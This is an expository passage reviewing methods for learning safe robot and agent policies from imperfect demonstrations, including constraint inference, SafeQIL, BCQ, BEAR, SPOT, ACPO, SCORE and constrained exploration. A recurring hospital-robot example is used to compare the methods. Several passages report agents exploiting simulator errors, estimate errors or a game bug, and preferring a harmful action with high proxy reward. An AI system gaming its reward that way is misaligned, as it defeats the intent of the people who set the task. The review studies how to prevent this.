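The engineers cannot infer that half a second of each, at (0.5, 0.5), is safe, even though it is less noisy than the first porter and less dazzling than the second. The hospital might require at least 2 seconds of warning in total, a rule that both porters obey but (0.5, 0.5) breaks. If the engineers knew that every rule set only a maximum, they could accept (0.5, 0.5), because it is lower than (1, 1) on both features. Lindner and colleagues prove that for any policy outside the hull, there is some set of rules that the policy breaks and all the demonstrations obey.

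The assumption that rules are linear also matters. If the hospital required one of the two signals to last two full seconds, both porters would comply, but a robot at (1, 1), giving one second of each signal at every corner, would not.

The safety proof holds even if the demonstrators were clumsy, because it does not depend on their trying to be efficient. Lindner and colleagues also show how to identify policies that are certainly unsafe, but this again requires assuming that the demonstrators were optimal. All other policies remain undecided, such as (0.5, 0.5) at the corner, and the researchers suggest that an agent could ask about them.

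The demonstrators' lack of skill still limits the agent's performance. If the new reward is also linear in the features, at least one demonstration is always among the best policies in the hull, so the agent cannot outperform the best demonstrator on that reward. Lindner and colleagues prove that the method eventually finds the best safe policy, but their proof assumes that the demonstrators are optimal or approximately optimal for a variety of goals. The method is more useful for tasks and environments that the demonstrations did not cover.

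Lindner and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator. They learned constraints from cars turning left and right at an intersection, then rewarded the agent for going straight. With about 200 demonstrations, the agent drove safely and well. When the search found no policy inside the hull, a default controller stopped the car before the intersection, which was safe but earned no reward.

Agents that learned a reward from the same demonstrations usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances. Some rules also cannot be expressed by any reward. Suppose each of two corridors may carry at most half of a robot's trips, so the robot must split its trips evenly. A reward can make an even split optimal only by valuing both corridors equally, but then always using the same corridor is also optimal.

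### One unsafe demonstration

Lindner and colleagues list the need for safe demonstrations as a main limitation. Suppose a third porter takes the blind corner without any warning, at (0, 0), and the engineers add this to the data. The hull is now a triangle that contains (0.5, 0.5), a mixture of one quarter of each careful porter and one half of the careless one. Every policy in the triangle breaks the 2-second rule except those on the original line from (2, 0) to (0, 2). A robot rewarded for saving battery power would choose (0, 0).

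The harm from one violation depends on how the engineers group the recordings. If a porter used the fire door in 1 of 100 recorded encounters and the engineers average all 100 into one demonstration, the hull allows the robot to use the door at most 1 percent of the time. The robot can still break a strict ban, but far less often than under a support constraint. If the engineers count each recording as a separate demonstration, the hull allows the robot to use the door every time.

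A single violation also causes Scobee and Sastry's method to fail, but for a different reason. Their algorithm cannot select a rule that any demonstration breaks, so it cannot infer a rule against using the fire door if even one demonstrator goes through it. They suggest that future versions should allow for rules that people occasionally break.

Unsafe demonstrations can be useful if someone labels them. In *Credit Assignment Safety Learning from Human Demonstrations*, Prabhakar and Billard (2021) ask people to mark whole runs as failures, without saying where each went wrong. Their method gives every point in a failed run a negative safety score, then removes the penalty from points that also appear in successful runs. The points that are still penalized show roughly where the danger is. In a simple two-dimensional simulation, the method located an obstacle that the algorithm had no information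 about. It also gave another area a lower safety score because few successful runs had passed through it. In the hospital, someone would still have to notice that the trip through the fire door was a failure, even though the delivery arrived early.

### SafeQIL: caution without explicit rules

Another problem is that inverse constrained reinforcement learning multiplies the scores of all the steps in a run, so one doubtful step can make the whole run count as unsafe. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, point out that an agent then gains nothing by returning to safety after a mistake. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, evaluates each step separately and does not produce an explicit set of rules.

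SafeQIL trains a classifier to estimate the probability that a state comes from the demonstrations. The agent learns mainly from the task reward in familiar states and mainly from a penalty in unfamiliar ones. The penalty grows as the state looks less like the demonstrations. SafeQIL also discourages the agent from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state more highly than the recorded action in the closest demonstrated state. An agent that has left the demonstrated states can therefore still expect to do better by returning to them.

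Papadopoulos and Vouros tested it on four simulated tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, with 40 demonstrations per task from a person using a keyboard. The table gives the average reward, then the average cost of safety violations. VICRL is a variant of inverse constrained reinforcement learning that estimates a range of possible constraints, and "imitation" is a method that rewards the agent for resembling the demonstrator. The table lists inverse constrained reinforcement learning twice, once with its own best settings and once with VICRL's.

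| Method | Reach goals | Circle within boundaries | Press buttons | Push an object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQIL | 5.3 / 34.2 | 27.1 / 29.3 | −3.8 / 70.1 | −0.6 / 57.2 |
| Inverse constrained RL, own settings | 23.2 / 62.6 | 28.4 / 177.9 | 0.3 / 222.0 | 0.0 / 203.1 |
| Inverse constrained RL, VICRL's settings | −0.5 / 42.8 | 8.2 / 34.1 | −15.8 / 145.9 | 1.2 / 178.8 |
| VICRL | 21.9 / 63.0 | 26.3 / 5.5 | −14.1 / 34.7 | −9.1 / 55.8 |
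| Imitation | 7.2 / 44.8 | 11.9 / 34.0 | 0.1 / 98.2 | 0.8 / 88.0 |
| Ordinary RL, no constraints | 27.5 / 49.2 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 19.5 / 299.3 | 1.5 / 245.4 |
| Human demonstrator | 11.4 / 0 | 24.3 / 0 | 14.1 / 0 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL had lower costs than both versions of inverse constrained reinforcement learning on all four tasks. Its advantage over VICRL is less clear, because VICRL had lower costs on three tasks. On one of these, the circling task, VICRL's cost was about a fifth of SafeQIL's, with nearly the same reward. On the other two, pressing buttons and pushing an object, VICRL's reward fell sharply, but SafeQIL's reward was negative too. SafeQIL's cost on the button task also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 73 over only three training runs. The pushing task was hard even without safety requirements, since ordinary reinforcement learning earned a reward of just 1.5.

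The human demonstrator broke no constraints on any task and earned more than SafeQIL on three of the four. The demonstrations were therefore safe, as all these methods require, but every trained agent still broke constraints. On the goal task, VICRL and one version of inverse constrained reinforcement learning had higher costs than an agent with no constraints.

It is also uncertain which parts of SafeQIL help. On the goal task, removing the penalty for unfamiliar states raised the cost from 34 to 45. Removing the cap on those states' estimated value instead lowered the cost from 34 to 29, although the results varied much more between training runs.

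Adding demonstrations generally worsened the results. Papadopoulos and Vouros collected up to eight times as many, and on the goal and pushing tasks nearly all the methods tended to trade off reward and cost less well as the data grew. They suspect that the demonstrator's habits drifted between sessions, so similar situations were paired with conflicting actions. This variety would enlarge a convex hull, provided all the behavior was safe, but it can make a single boundary between familiar and unfamiliar behavior harder to learn.

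## Restricting an agent to actions that appear in the data

SafeQIL caps the value of unfamiliar states because an agent's estimates are unreliable there. In offline reinforcement learning, estimates for unfamiliar actions are just as unreliable, so many methods restrict the agent to actions that appear in the data.

### Why untried actions look good

An offline agent learns Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. For each recorded step from s to a next state s′, training moves the estimate toward

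r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the recorded reward, and γ again gives later rewards less weight. The maximum covers every action a′ the agent could take in s′, including those nobody took there.

For those untried actions, the estimate is a guess based on similar cases. Some guesses are too high and others too low, but taking the maximum favors the high ones. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 1, and the guesses have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest guess will then average about 2.5. Training carries this inflated value back to earlier states. The recordings contain no examples of the untried actions, so they can't correct the overestimate.

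Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this extrapolation error. They trained two copies of the same algorithm to control a simulated hopping robot from the same growing dataset, but only one copy chose the actions that went into the dataset. That copy could try an action it had overvalued, receive less reward than predicted and lower its estimate. The other copy did much worse in every trial. The algorithm also failed to learn the task when given a million steps from a trained expert, and it soon preferred actions that the expert had not taken.

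More data of the same kind does not solve the problem either. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained a standard algorithm on expert recordings of a simulated running robot. It predicted very high rewards but received negative ones, however many recordings it had. Ordinary algorithms often did well on data from a policy that acted at random, because such data contain every kind of action, while an expert repeats only a few good ones.

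### Proposing only likely actions

Fujimoto and colleagues restrict the agent with batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ). A generative model trained on the recordings proposes n actions that the demonstrator might take in the current state. A second network adjusts each proposal by at most Φ to raise its estimated value, and the agent takes the adjusted action with the highest estimate. Together, n and Φ control how far the agent can depart from the demonstrator's behavior. With one proposal and no adjustment, BCQ is behavior cloning, and as n and Φ grow, it approaches ordinary reinforcement learning.

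In environments without randomness, a simplified version of BCQ provably does at least as well as the demonstrator from any recorded state. In experiments, BCQ also clearly outperformed a flawed demonstrator, an expert controller that acted at random 30 percent of the time and had noise added to its other actions. Cloning and standard reinforcement learning did poorly. But these flaws were easy to filter out, because 70 percent of the actions were still the expert's, apart from the added noise.

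BCQ may never evaluate a good action that is rare in the data. If the demonstrator takes an action 4 percent of the time, it has only about a one-in-three chance of appearing among ten proposals.

### BEAR: limiting which actions, but not how often

Kumar and colleagues argue that an agent needs to avoid actions missing from the data, but does not need to match the demonstrator's frequencies. Their method, BEAR (short for bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), aims to choose the best policy from this set:

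Π_ε = {π : π(a|s) = 0 whenever β(a|s) < ε}

Here β is the demonstrator's policy, so this is a support constraint with a cutoff at ε. Ignoring frequencies matters most when the demonstrator acts almost at random. An agent that must resemble this demonstrator also has to act almost at random, but an agent limited to Π_ε can always take the best action.

A smaller ε allows more policies, which has a cost as well as a benefit. Kumar and colleagues express the trade-off as a bound on how far the agent's expected reward can fall short of the best possible. With slightly simplified notation, it is

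shortfall ≤ [γ / (1 − γ)²] · C · δ + L / (1 − γ)

- δ is the error that one round of training leaves in the value estimates, for the worst allowed policy.
- C measures data coverage. It is 1 if the agent can only follow the demonstrator's policy, and it grows as the allowed policies lead to states that are rarer in the data. It can be infinite.
- L is the lost optimality, meaning the most that the agent can lose in one step because the best action is forbidden.

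Allowing more policies raises C and lowers L. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 9,900 · C · δ + 100 · L. Even with perfect coverage (C = 1), an estimation error δ of 0.01 adds as much to the bound as a loss L of 0.99 per step. This is a worst case, but it shows why accurate estimates can matter more than a wider choice of actions.

A second result gives an upper bound on C for the set Π_ε. The bound depends on the rarest state that the allowed actions can lead to. If a series of ordinary actions, such as the robot reversing twenty times in a row, leads to a state the demonstrator almost never visited, the bound becomes very large and the guarantee is of little use.

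BEAR cannot apply the cutoff directly because β is unknown. Instead, it compares a few of the agent's actions with a few from the data, using a distance between samples called the maximum mean discrepancy. With only four or five samples, this distance depends little on how often each action occurs, but it still increases when the agent's actions are far from the recorded ones. Kumar and colleagues support this approximation with simulations rather than a proof.

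The main experiment used medium-quality data to simulate imperfect demonstrations. For each simulated robot, the researchers recorded one million steps from a partly trained controller and averaged the results over five training runs with different random seeds. BEAR beat BCQ and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm by large margins. BCQ's scores were often close to those of behavior cloning. KL control, which penalizes the agent's KL divergence from the demonstrator, usually did about as well as behavior cloning or worse.

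Kumar and colleagues also replaced BEAR's distance with the KL divergence and left the rest of the method unchanged. This version did well in some cases, such as on near-optimal data, where matching the demonstrator's frequencies does little harm. On medium-quality data it did worse than the original, even after careful tuning.

These results favor a looser limit than KL, but they do not show that BEAR kept the agent within the support. In *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022) measured how likely each agent's actions were under the demonstrator's policy. They found that BEAR limited the agent more loosely than other methods did and performed poorly.

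### SPOT and Only Support Constraint

Wu and colleagues propose a more direct method, SPOT. It first trains a density model to estimate how likely the demonstrator is to take any given action. The agent then learns to choose the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + λ · log β(a|s)

The second term is a penalty that grows as the action becomes less likely, and λ sets its strength. D4RL is a standard benchmark where a score of 100 roughly matches an expert. On nine of its datasets of simulated running and hopping, SPOT scored a total of 773, compared with 699 for the best earlier method in the comparison. On six maze datasets, SPOT came second with 360, behind a method that scored 392.

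To choose λ, Wu and colleagues trained agents with several values and ran them in the environment to see which did best. They acknowledge that such extensive testing is impractical in real applications. In the hospital, it could mean letting a robot with too weak a limit drive through the corridors.

SPOT also penalizes recorded actions unequally, depending on how common each one is. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect in a small grid where only one zigzag path leads to the goal. The demonstrator takes the right step less often as the goal gets closer. SPOT chose the right step while it was fairly common, but failed once the wrong step became much more common.

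Their method, Only Support Constraint, applies a fixed penalty to any action below a probability cutoff and none to actions above it. It scored 818 on the same nine running and hopping datasets and 374 on the mazes. Because the penalty jumps at the cutoff, errors in the estimated probabilities matter more there, so Gao and colleagues estimate them with a diffusion model, a more flexible kind of generative model than the one in SPOT. The penalty worked less well in many of the tests when they used the simpler model.

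More recent work also argues for support constraints. *LASER* (2026) notes that penalties for departing from the demonstrator can fail to exclude unseen actions or limit improvement, depending on the distance measure used. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026) relaxes a KL limit into a support constraint for a language model that handles online reviews.

### From support constraints to imitation

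Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, show that support constraints, KL constraints and imitation can all come from one formula. They start with this problem:

maximize the average of Q(s, a) − α · log π(a|s), subject to the average of log β(a|s) ≥ m

The term with α rewards the agent for varying its actions, and a larger α produces a more random policy. The constraint requires the agent's actions to be likely enough, on average, under the demonstrator's policy. The solution takes three steps:

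1. Add the constraint to the objective with a multiplier λ ≥ 0, and add a term ν that makes the probabilities in each state sum to one.
2. Set the derivative with respect to π(a|s) to zero, which gives Q − α(1 + log π) + λ log β + ν = 0.
3. Solve for log π and take the exponential of both sides. The parts that are the same for every action only rescale the result.

This leaves

π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/α) · β(a|s)^(λ/α)

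With λ = α, the exponent on β is 1, so the demonstrator's probabilities enter the formula unchanged. This is the KL solution that Amin and colleagues started from. With λ = 0, the exponent is 0, and the demonstrator's frequencies no longer matter. When λ is very large, β outweighs the reward. Han and colleagues describe this case as weighted behavior cloning, but the formula favors the demonstrator's most common action instead of matching how often each action was taken, much like the majority vote in the chess experiment.

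The formula for λ = 0 is just exp(Q/α), which does not mention the demonstrator at all. It would give an untried action with a high estimated value a high probability. Unseen actions are excluded only because training samples from the data. The algorithm adjusts the policy to make recorded actions more probable, giving each one the weight

exp(A(s, a)/α) · β(a|s)^((λ − α)/α)

where A is how much better the action is than the average in that state. An action that never appears in the data never receives any weight. At λ = 0, the formula divides each weight by β, which cancels out the action's frequency in the recordings. Han and colleagues show that if training samples actions from the learned policy instead, the λ = 0 case becomes soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with no limit on actions.

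### A rare good action and a rare harmful one

Suppose another porter responds to the trolley in four ways. This porter waits 75 percent of the time, takes a detour 20 percent, squeezes past 4 percent and uses the fire door 1 percent. The proxy rewards are 1, 0.5, 2 and 3, in that order. The two rare actions therefore score highest, but of those two, only squeezing past is safe.

Each encounter is a single decision, so Q is just the reward. With α = 0.5, exp(Q/α) is 7.4 for waiting, 2.7 for the detour, 54.6 for squeezing past and 403.4 for the fire door. Multiplying each number by the porter's probability to the power λ/α, then rescaling, gives these percentages:

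| Policy | Wait | Detour | Squeeze past | Fire door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porter | 75 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| λ = 0 (support constraint) | 2 | 1 | 12 | 86 |
| λ = α (KL constraint) | 45 | 4 | 18 | 33 |
| λ = 2α (closer to imitation) | 95 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| λ = 0, without actions below 0.02 | 11 | 4 | 84 | 0 |

The support constraint again favors the fire door, because each recording of it counts about 4,100 times as much in training as a recording of waiting. The KL constraint lowers the robot's use of the door to 33 percent, and doubling λ lowers it to about 1 percent. But at that setting the robot waits more often than the porter did and squeezes past only half as often as the porter. No value of λ makes it squeeze past more than about 20 percent of the time.

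With SPOT's penalty, no value of λ gives squeezing past the highest total here. The fire door has the highest total when λ is below about 0.46, and waiting does when λ is higher. Squeezing past beats waiting only when λ is below 0.34, and it beats the fire door only when λ is above 0.72.

A cutoff at 0.02 works much better. It rules out the fire door but still allows squeezing past, and the agent then chooses among the remaining actions by reward. Only Support Constraint would also choose correctly with this cutoff, as long as its penalty was larger than 1, the difference in reward between the fire door and squeezing past.

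But the cutoff works only because the harmful action is the rarer of the two. Suppose the porter uses the fire door 4 percent of the time and squeezes past 1 percent of the time. The same cutoff then removes squeezing past, and the robot uses the fire door 98 percent of the time. Without the cutoff, it uses the fire door 86 percent of the time at λ = 0, 71 percent at λ = α and 13 percent at λ = 2α.

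An action's rarity in the data does not show whether it is good or bad. An action may be rare because it is forbidden or because it takes skill that the porter seldom has. The engineers would need to know which action was harmful to choose a frequency cutoff that separates the two, and then they could forbid that action directly.

### How an adjustable limit performs

Han and colleagues turn their formula into an algorithm, ACPO, that adjusts λ during training. It raises λ when the agent's actions are too unlikely on average under the demonstrator's policy, and lowers λ when they are more likely than required.

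ACPO scored a total of 512 on NeoRL2, a benchmark with seven datasets that imitate practical problems such as delayed effects and limited data. The best baseline, an ordinary algorithm with a penalty for departing from recorded actions, scored 449, and the recorded behavior itself scored 426. ACPO had the highest score on four of the seven datasets, though each result comes from only three training runs.

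On D4RL, the advantage was smaller. ACPO scored 803 on the running and hopping datasets, against 798 for the next-best method, and two methods beat it on the mazes. SPOT did well on running and hopping but scored zero on both Kitchen datasets, where ACPO scored 137 in total. The Kitchen datasets contain no optimal recordings of a robot arm's tasks, so an agent has to combine parts of different recordings.

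The result most relevant to safety is on a NeoRL2 task called SafetyHalfCheetah. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025), which also uses this task, notes that the benchmark includes global safety constraints. ACPO scored 67.1, while the recorded behavior scored 73.6. None of the other seven methods beat the recorded behavior either, and one scored −422. Each result is a single overall score, so it is unclear whether the agents lost points by breaking a constraint or by running badly.

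In training, λ typically rose and then fell. Han and colleagues explain that the agent has to stay closer to the data while its early value estimates are unreliable, and that the limit can loosen as the estimates improve. Loosening the limit makes sense when its purpose is to avoid extrapolation error, but better estimates would not make the fire door less attractive to the agent, because the door's proxy reward really is 3.

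### Errors in estimating what demonstrators would do

The trolley example assumes the engineers know the porter's exact probabilities. If they estimated them from 100 recordings, an action with a true probability of 0.01 would have a 26 percent chance of appearing at least twice and passing the 0.02 cutoff. An action with a true probability of 0.04 would have a 9 percent chance of appearing at most once and failing it.

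Most robots face a harder problem, because they are rarely in exactly the same state twice and their actions vary continuously. A density model must therefore estimate probabilities from similar states and actions, and it can assign a high probability to an action that nobody has taken.

Han and colleagues compared two density models on nine D4RL datasets: a simple bell curve and a variational autoencoder, the more flexible model that SPOT uses. Agents trained with the two models performed about equally well on most datasets, but the agent with the autoencoder did clearly worse on two walking datasets. To find out why, the researchers added random noise to recorded actions and used both models to estimate how likely the altered actions were. The autoencoder often gave them too high a probability.

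Such an error can bring back the problem the limit was meant to solve. Suppose the robot could also push the trolley aside, which the porter never tried. The density model mistakenly gives this action a probability of 0.03, and the agent overestimates its value at 4. Pushing the trolley then passes the cutoff. With λ = 0, a policy that chooses among all actions above the cutoff pushes the trolley about 98 percent of the time. LS3's planner exploited errors in its safe-set estimate in much the same way.

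### Flawed demonstrations on a real robot hand

Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, do not need a density estimate. People remotely controlled a robot arm and hand to record 890 demonstrations of eight tasks, such as pinching a cube and pouring a ball from one cup into another. For each task, the researchers trained a generative model that takes the robot's observations and random noise and outputs an action. Their method, SCORE, leaves this model unchanged and trains a second policy to choose the noise instead of drawing it at random. The robot can therefore take only actions that the first model can generate.

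This second stage takes place in simulation. Simulated physics is never quite right, and without the limit, an agent learns to exploit the errors. The table shows average success rates in percent. Conditions varied more in the simulated tests than in the real ones, which partly explains why some methods did better on the real robot than in simulation.

| Method | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
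| Cloned policy | 1.8 | 37.8 |
| Reinforcement learning without a limit | 61.8 | 17.8 |
| Penalty for departing from demonstrations | 62.4 | 26.9 |
| Small corrections to the cloned policy | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| SCORE, choosing only the noise | 76.1 | 79.2 |
| SCORE with small corrections | 76.2 | 89.9 |

The agent without a limit learned to hit the table hard and to trap a ball in a way that worked only in simulation. Penalties forced a compromise. On the cube task, the best of the five penalty strengths that Yu and colleagues tried succeeded 60 percent of the time on the real robot, compared with 30 percent for the cloned policy and 100 percent for SCORE. The best version of SCORE makes small corrections that can take an action slightly outside what the model generates, so it is not a strict support constraint.

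Another experiment on the cube task tested whether clumsy demonstrations are useful. Yu and colleagues trained one model on 110 good demonstrations and another on 70 of these plus 40 in which the operator deliberately missed, dropped or knocked the cube before recovering. The two cloned policies performed about equally well. After training with SCORE, the policy from only good demonstrations succeeded 40 percent of the time, and the one from mixed demonstrations succeeded 100 percent of the time. The clumsy demonstrations had added ways to recover from mistakes, which could then be selected using the reward. The operators in these recordings were clumsy but safe. If they had sometimes hit the table hard, the model could have learned to generate that too.

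SCORE can only improve behavior that the model already produces at least occasionally. A model trained to grasp bottles sometimes pinched them by the neck, and training in simulation adapted this movement to picking up a carrot. The success rate on the real robot rose from 22 to 67 percent. A model trained to grasp cups never pinched anything, and the same training failed to teach it to pick up the carrot.

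## Using demonstrations to guide exploration

SCORE could not teach a robot to pinch a carrot when the demonstrations contained no pinching, because its limit on behavior stays in place throughout training. Guided exploration has no permanent limit. The agent starts by searching near the demonstrations because it has no other way to find reward, and it can leave them once it finds something better.

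### Why undirected search fails

A reward is sparse when the agent receives nothing until it has completed a large part of the task. For example, a hospital robot might receive one point for delivering medicine and nothing before that. An agent that starts with random actions can't begin to learn from such a reward until it succeeds by chance.

*Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) illustrates the problem with a walk along a cliff. At each of N positions, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it over the edge and back to the start. The only reward is at the far end. A random agent needs on the order of 2^N steps to reach it, or about a thousand for 10 positions and a billion for 30.

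The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is similar. To get the first key, the player has to climb down a ladder and a rope, go down another ladder, jump over a skull and climb up a third ladder. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that a standard algorithm that explored by sometimes acting at random still scored 0 after 200 million frames.

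Salimans and Chen avoided this problem using only one recorded game. They started each training run near the end of the recording, where the agent was one jump away from a reward. Once at least 20 percent of runs matched the human's score from there, they moved the starting point a little earlier, and repeated this until they reached the beginning. On the cliff, this reduces the training time from about 2^N steps to about N². In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scored 74,500, compared with 71,500 for the recording. But the method requires engineers to place the agent in any recorded state, which is much harder in a hospital corridor than in a game.

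Copying human recordings works much less well than using them to guide exploration. In *Expert-augmented actor-critic for ViZDoom and Montezuma's Revenge* (Garmulewicz, 2018), an agent trained to copy near-perfect human games with scores above 30,000 scored 575. An agent that learned from reward and used the same kind of data to guide its exploration consistently scored above 27,000. In some experiments, the guided agent also found a previously unreported bug worth more than 800,000 points. Guidance from human play helped it find rewards but did not make it keep playing as people do.

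### How a penalty moves the best policy

Jing and colleagues compare two ways to keep an agent near a flawed demonstrator. Both measure the distance between occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. With η for expected total reward, ρ for an occupancy measure and D for the distance, the two objectives are:

- Penalty: minimize −η(agent) + λ · D(ρ_agent, ρ_demonstrator).
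- Constraint: maximize η(agent), subject to D(ρ_agent, ρ_demonstrator) ≤ d.

If the demonstrator is perfect, the penalty does no harm, because the policy with the highest reward is also at distance zero. With a flawed demonstrator, maximizing reward conflicts with staying close to the demonstrator. A tiny shift from the best policy toward the demonstrator reduces the distance but barely lowers reward, because reward is flat at its maximum. The penalized agent therefore learns a policy that earns less reward than the best one.

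Suppose the hospital's reward for driving down a corridor at x meters per second is −(x − 1.5)², so that the best speed is 1.5, but the porter drives at 0.9. With a penalty of λ(x − 0.9)², the best speed becomes

x = (1.5 + 0.9λ) / (1 + λ)

This is 1.2 for λ = 1 and about 1.45 for λ = 0.1. It reaches 1.5 only when there is no penalty. A constraint that keeps the robot within d of the porter's speed gives exactly 1.5 whenever d is at least 0.6.

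With a tighter tolerance of 0.3, the constrained robot drives at 1.2, just like the robot with λ = 1. A constraint stops pulling on the agent once it is within the tolerance, but this only helps if the tolerance is wide enough to include the best policy. A penalty can do the same if it applies only to the distance beyond the tolerance. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026), for example, uses a quadratic penalty to enforce constraints on an agent that explores without any task reward.

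### The constrained update

For D, Jing and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy, the same sample-based distance as in BEAR. Each pair of recorded steps gets a similarity between 0 and 1, which is higher when their states and actions are closer. Then

D² = average similarity within the agent's samples + average similarity within the demonstrations − 2 · average similarity between the two groups

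With the similarity function that they chose, D is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and collect samples.
2. Estimate g, the direction of parameter change that raises reward fastest, and b, the direction that raises D fastest.
3. Find the small change Δ that promises the most extra reward while keeping D within the current tolerance. A separate limit on the KL divergence between the old and new policies keeps the change small, because a few demonstrations give only a rough estimate of D.
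4. Apply the change, shortening it if the new policy turns out to break a limit.
5. If no small change can satisfy both limits, ignore the reward for now and just reduce D. This is the recovery step.
6. Multiply the tolerance by 1 + ε.

The change in step 3 has the form

Δ = H⁻¹(g − ν · b) / κ

where H describes how strongly each parameter affects the policy's behavior. The numbers κ and ν enforce the two limits, and they are the only unknowns in the calculation, however many parameters the network has. If the best change for reward already stays within the tolerance, ν is zero, b drops out, and the demonstrations have no influence on that update.

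An untrained network acts more or less at random, so it is usually far outside the tolerance. Training therefore tends to begin with recovery steps, which amount to imitation, and shift to optimizing reward later.

### One flawed recording on six tasks

Jing and colleagues tested this method on six simulated control tasks. For each task, they trained a controller on a detailed reward and recorded a single run of a version from partway through training. The new agents received only a sparse reward, such as one point after moving a certain distance. The table gives their scores on the original, detailed reward. "Best penalty method" is the best of three: a fixed penalty, a penalty that shrinks during training, and POfD, an earlier method that learns its own distance measure.

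| Task | Demonstration | RL alone | Imitation alone | Imitation, then RL | Best penalty method | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 81 | −1 | 83 | 83 | 79 | 83 |
| DoublePendulum | 1,488 | 303 | 218 | 8,929 | 1,903 | 9,331 |
| Hopper | 970 | 17 | 119 | 1,356 | 1,225 | 2,330 |
| Walker2d | 1,844 | 2 | 9 | 2,607 | 286 | 3,484 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,110 | 979 | 162 | 3,832 | 2,802 | 4,107 |
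| Ant | 1,942 | −2,333 | 968 | −5,377 | −69 | 2,646 |

The constraint method beat the demonstration on every task, and it beat the penalty methods by a wide margin on all but MountainCar. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it was the only method to score higher than the demonstration.

The simplest alternative, imitation followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, did better than the penalties on five tasks. On three of these, it came within 7 percent of the constraint method, so much of the benefit on those three seems to come from starting near the demonstration. The constraint made a much larger difference on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. On Ant, the agent that started with imitation did far worse than one that had no demonstration.

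These results don't show that the shifted optimum caused the penalty methods to do worse. In another test, on HalfCheetah, Jing and colleagues replaced increasing amounts of the flawed data with expert data. Their theory implies that a penalty doesn't shift the optimum when the data are perfect, but the constraint method still beat POfD in that case, so some of its advantage must have another source. One candidate is POfD's adversarial training, which they say makes it harder for the agent to converge. The quality of the demonstrations also had a large effect on every method in this test, including the constraint method.

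### A tolerance that grows without end

Jing and colleagues prove that some finite tolerance always includes the best policy. This guarantee is weak because that tolerance may be too large to narrow the search. Their distance is at most √2 (about 1.41) when it compares distributions that each sum to one, so a tolerance of √2 includes every policy in any task, including the best one.

Their experiments on HalfCheetah, with fixed tolerances of 1, 0.1, 0.001 and 0.000001, show the same tradeoff. When the tolerance was relatively large, the demonstrations gave the agent almost no guidance, and when it was too small, the agent's final performance suffered. Tolerances that grew during training generally worked better than fixed ones. Engineers don't have to guess the right value for a growing tolerance, because it starts small and passes through the useful range.

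The tolerance grows geometrically. At ε = 0.002, the fastest rate tested, it doubles about every 347 updates. If it starts at 0.001, it reaches 1.41 after about 3,600 updates and excludes nothing after that. At the slowest rate, ε = 0.000001, doubling takes about 693,000 updates, so the tolerance is fixed for most practical purposes.

The porter who never used the fire door shows what this means for safety. Suppose two actions at the trolley have similarity 1 if they are the same and 0 otherwise. D is then the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of probabilities:

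| Tolerance | Updates needed from 0.001 | Most the robot can use the fire door |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.08% |
| 0.1 | about 2,300 | 8% |
| 0.99 | about 3,450 | 80% |
| 1.26 | about 3,570 | 100% |

The distance stays finite even for actions that the porter never took, so the robot may occasionally use the door from the start. A KL limit would rule the door out at any finite tolerance. The robot needs a tolerance of at least 0.99 to squeeze past every time, which is the best safe behavior. But that tolerance also allows it to use the door 70 percent of the time and squeeze past the other 30 percent, which earns a higher proxy reward.

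A growing tolerance can therefore help an agent find its first rewards, but it cannot serve as a lasting safety limit. Engineers could keep some limit in place by stopping the growth early, but they would have to know when to stop.

### Moving the reference instead of loosening the limit

Gong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Regularized Policy Optimization with Imperfect Demonstrations*, keep a KL penalty but improve the demonstrations it refers to. They first prove a bound on how much the agent's reward can differ from the demonstrator's, for tasks of H steps where reward depends only on the state:

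|J(agent) − J(demonstrator)| ≤ r_max · √(2H · KL)

J is the average reward per step and r_max is the largest reward in absolute value. The bound is too loose to explain much. The J values of two policies can't differ by more than 2 · r_max, and in a run of 1,000 steps the bound exceeds that once the KL divergence passes 0.002 nats. In the experiments, every agent that had moved away from the clone had a divergence of at least 0.06 nats.

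In their experiments, a simulated running robot's score rose from 4,967 for the cloned policy to about 7,400 as they weakened the penalty. A hopping robot's score rose from 1,673 to 2,642, then fell to 1,626 when the penalty became very weak. A strong penalty can hold an agent back by pulling it toward flawed behavior, but a very weak one can leave it searching too widely.

Their method, IRPO, works in rounds:

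1. Clone the current demonstrations.
2. Improve the clone by reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty for departing from it.
3. Record the improved agent, and replace poorer demonstrations with its better ones.
4. Start again with a new clone.

On a task of controlling a simulated aircraft's orientation, a single round with a fixed penalty succeeded 38 percent of the time. IRPO reached 54 percent in its second round, and 72 percent in its fourth with the best penalty strength. It also worked with 613 recordings of people playing, though the success rate rose only from 29 to 36 percent between the first two rounds.

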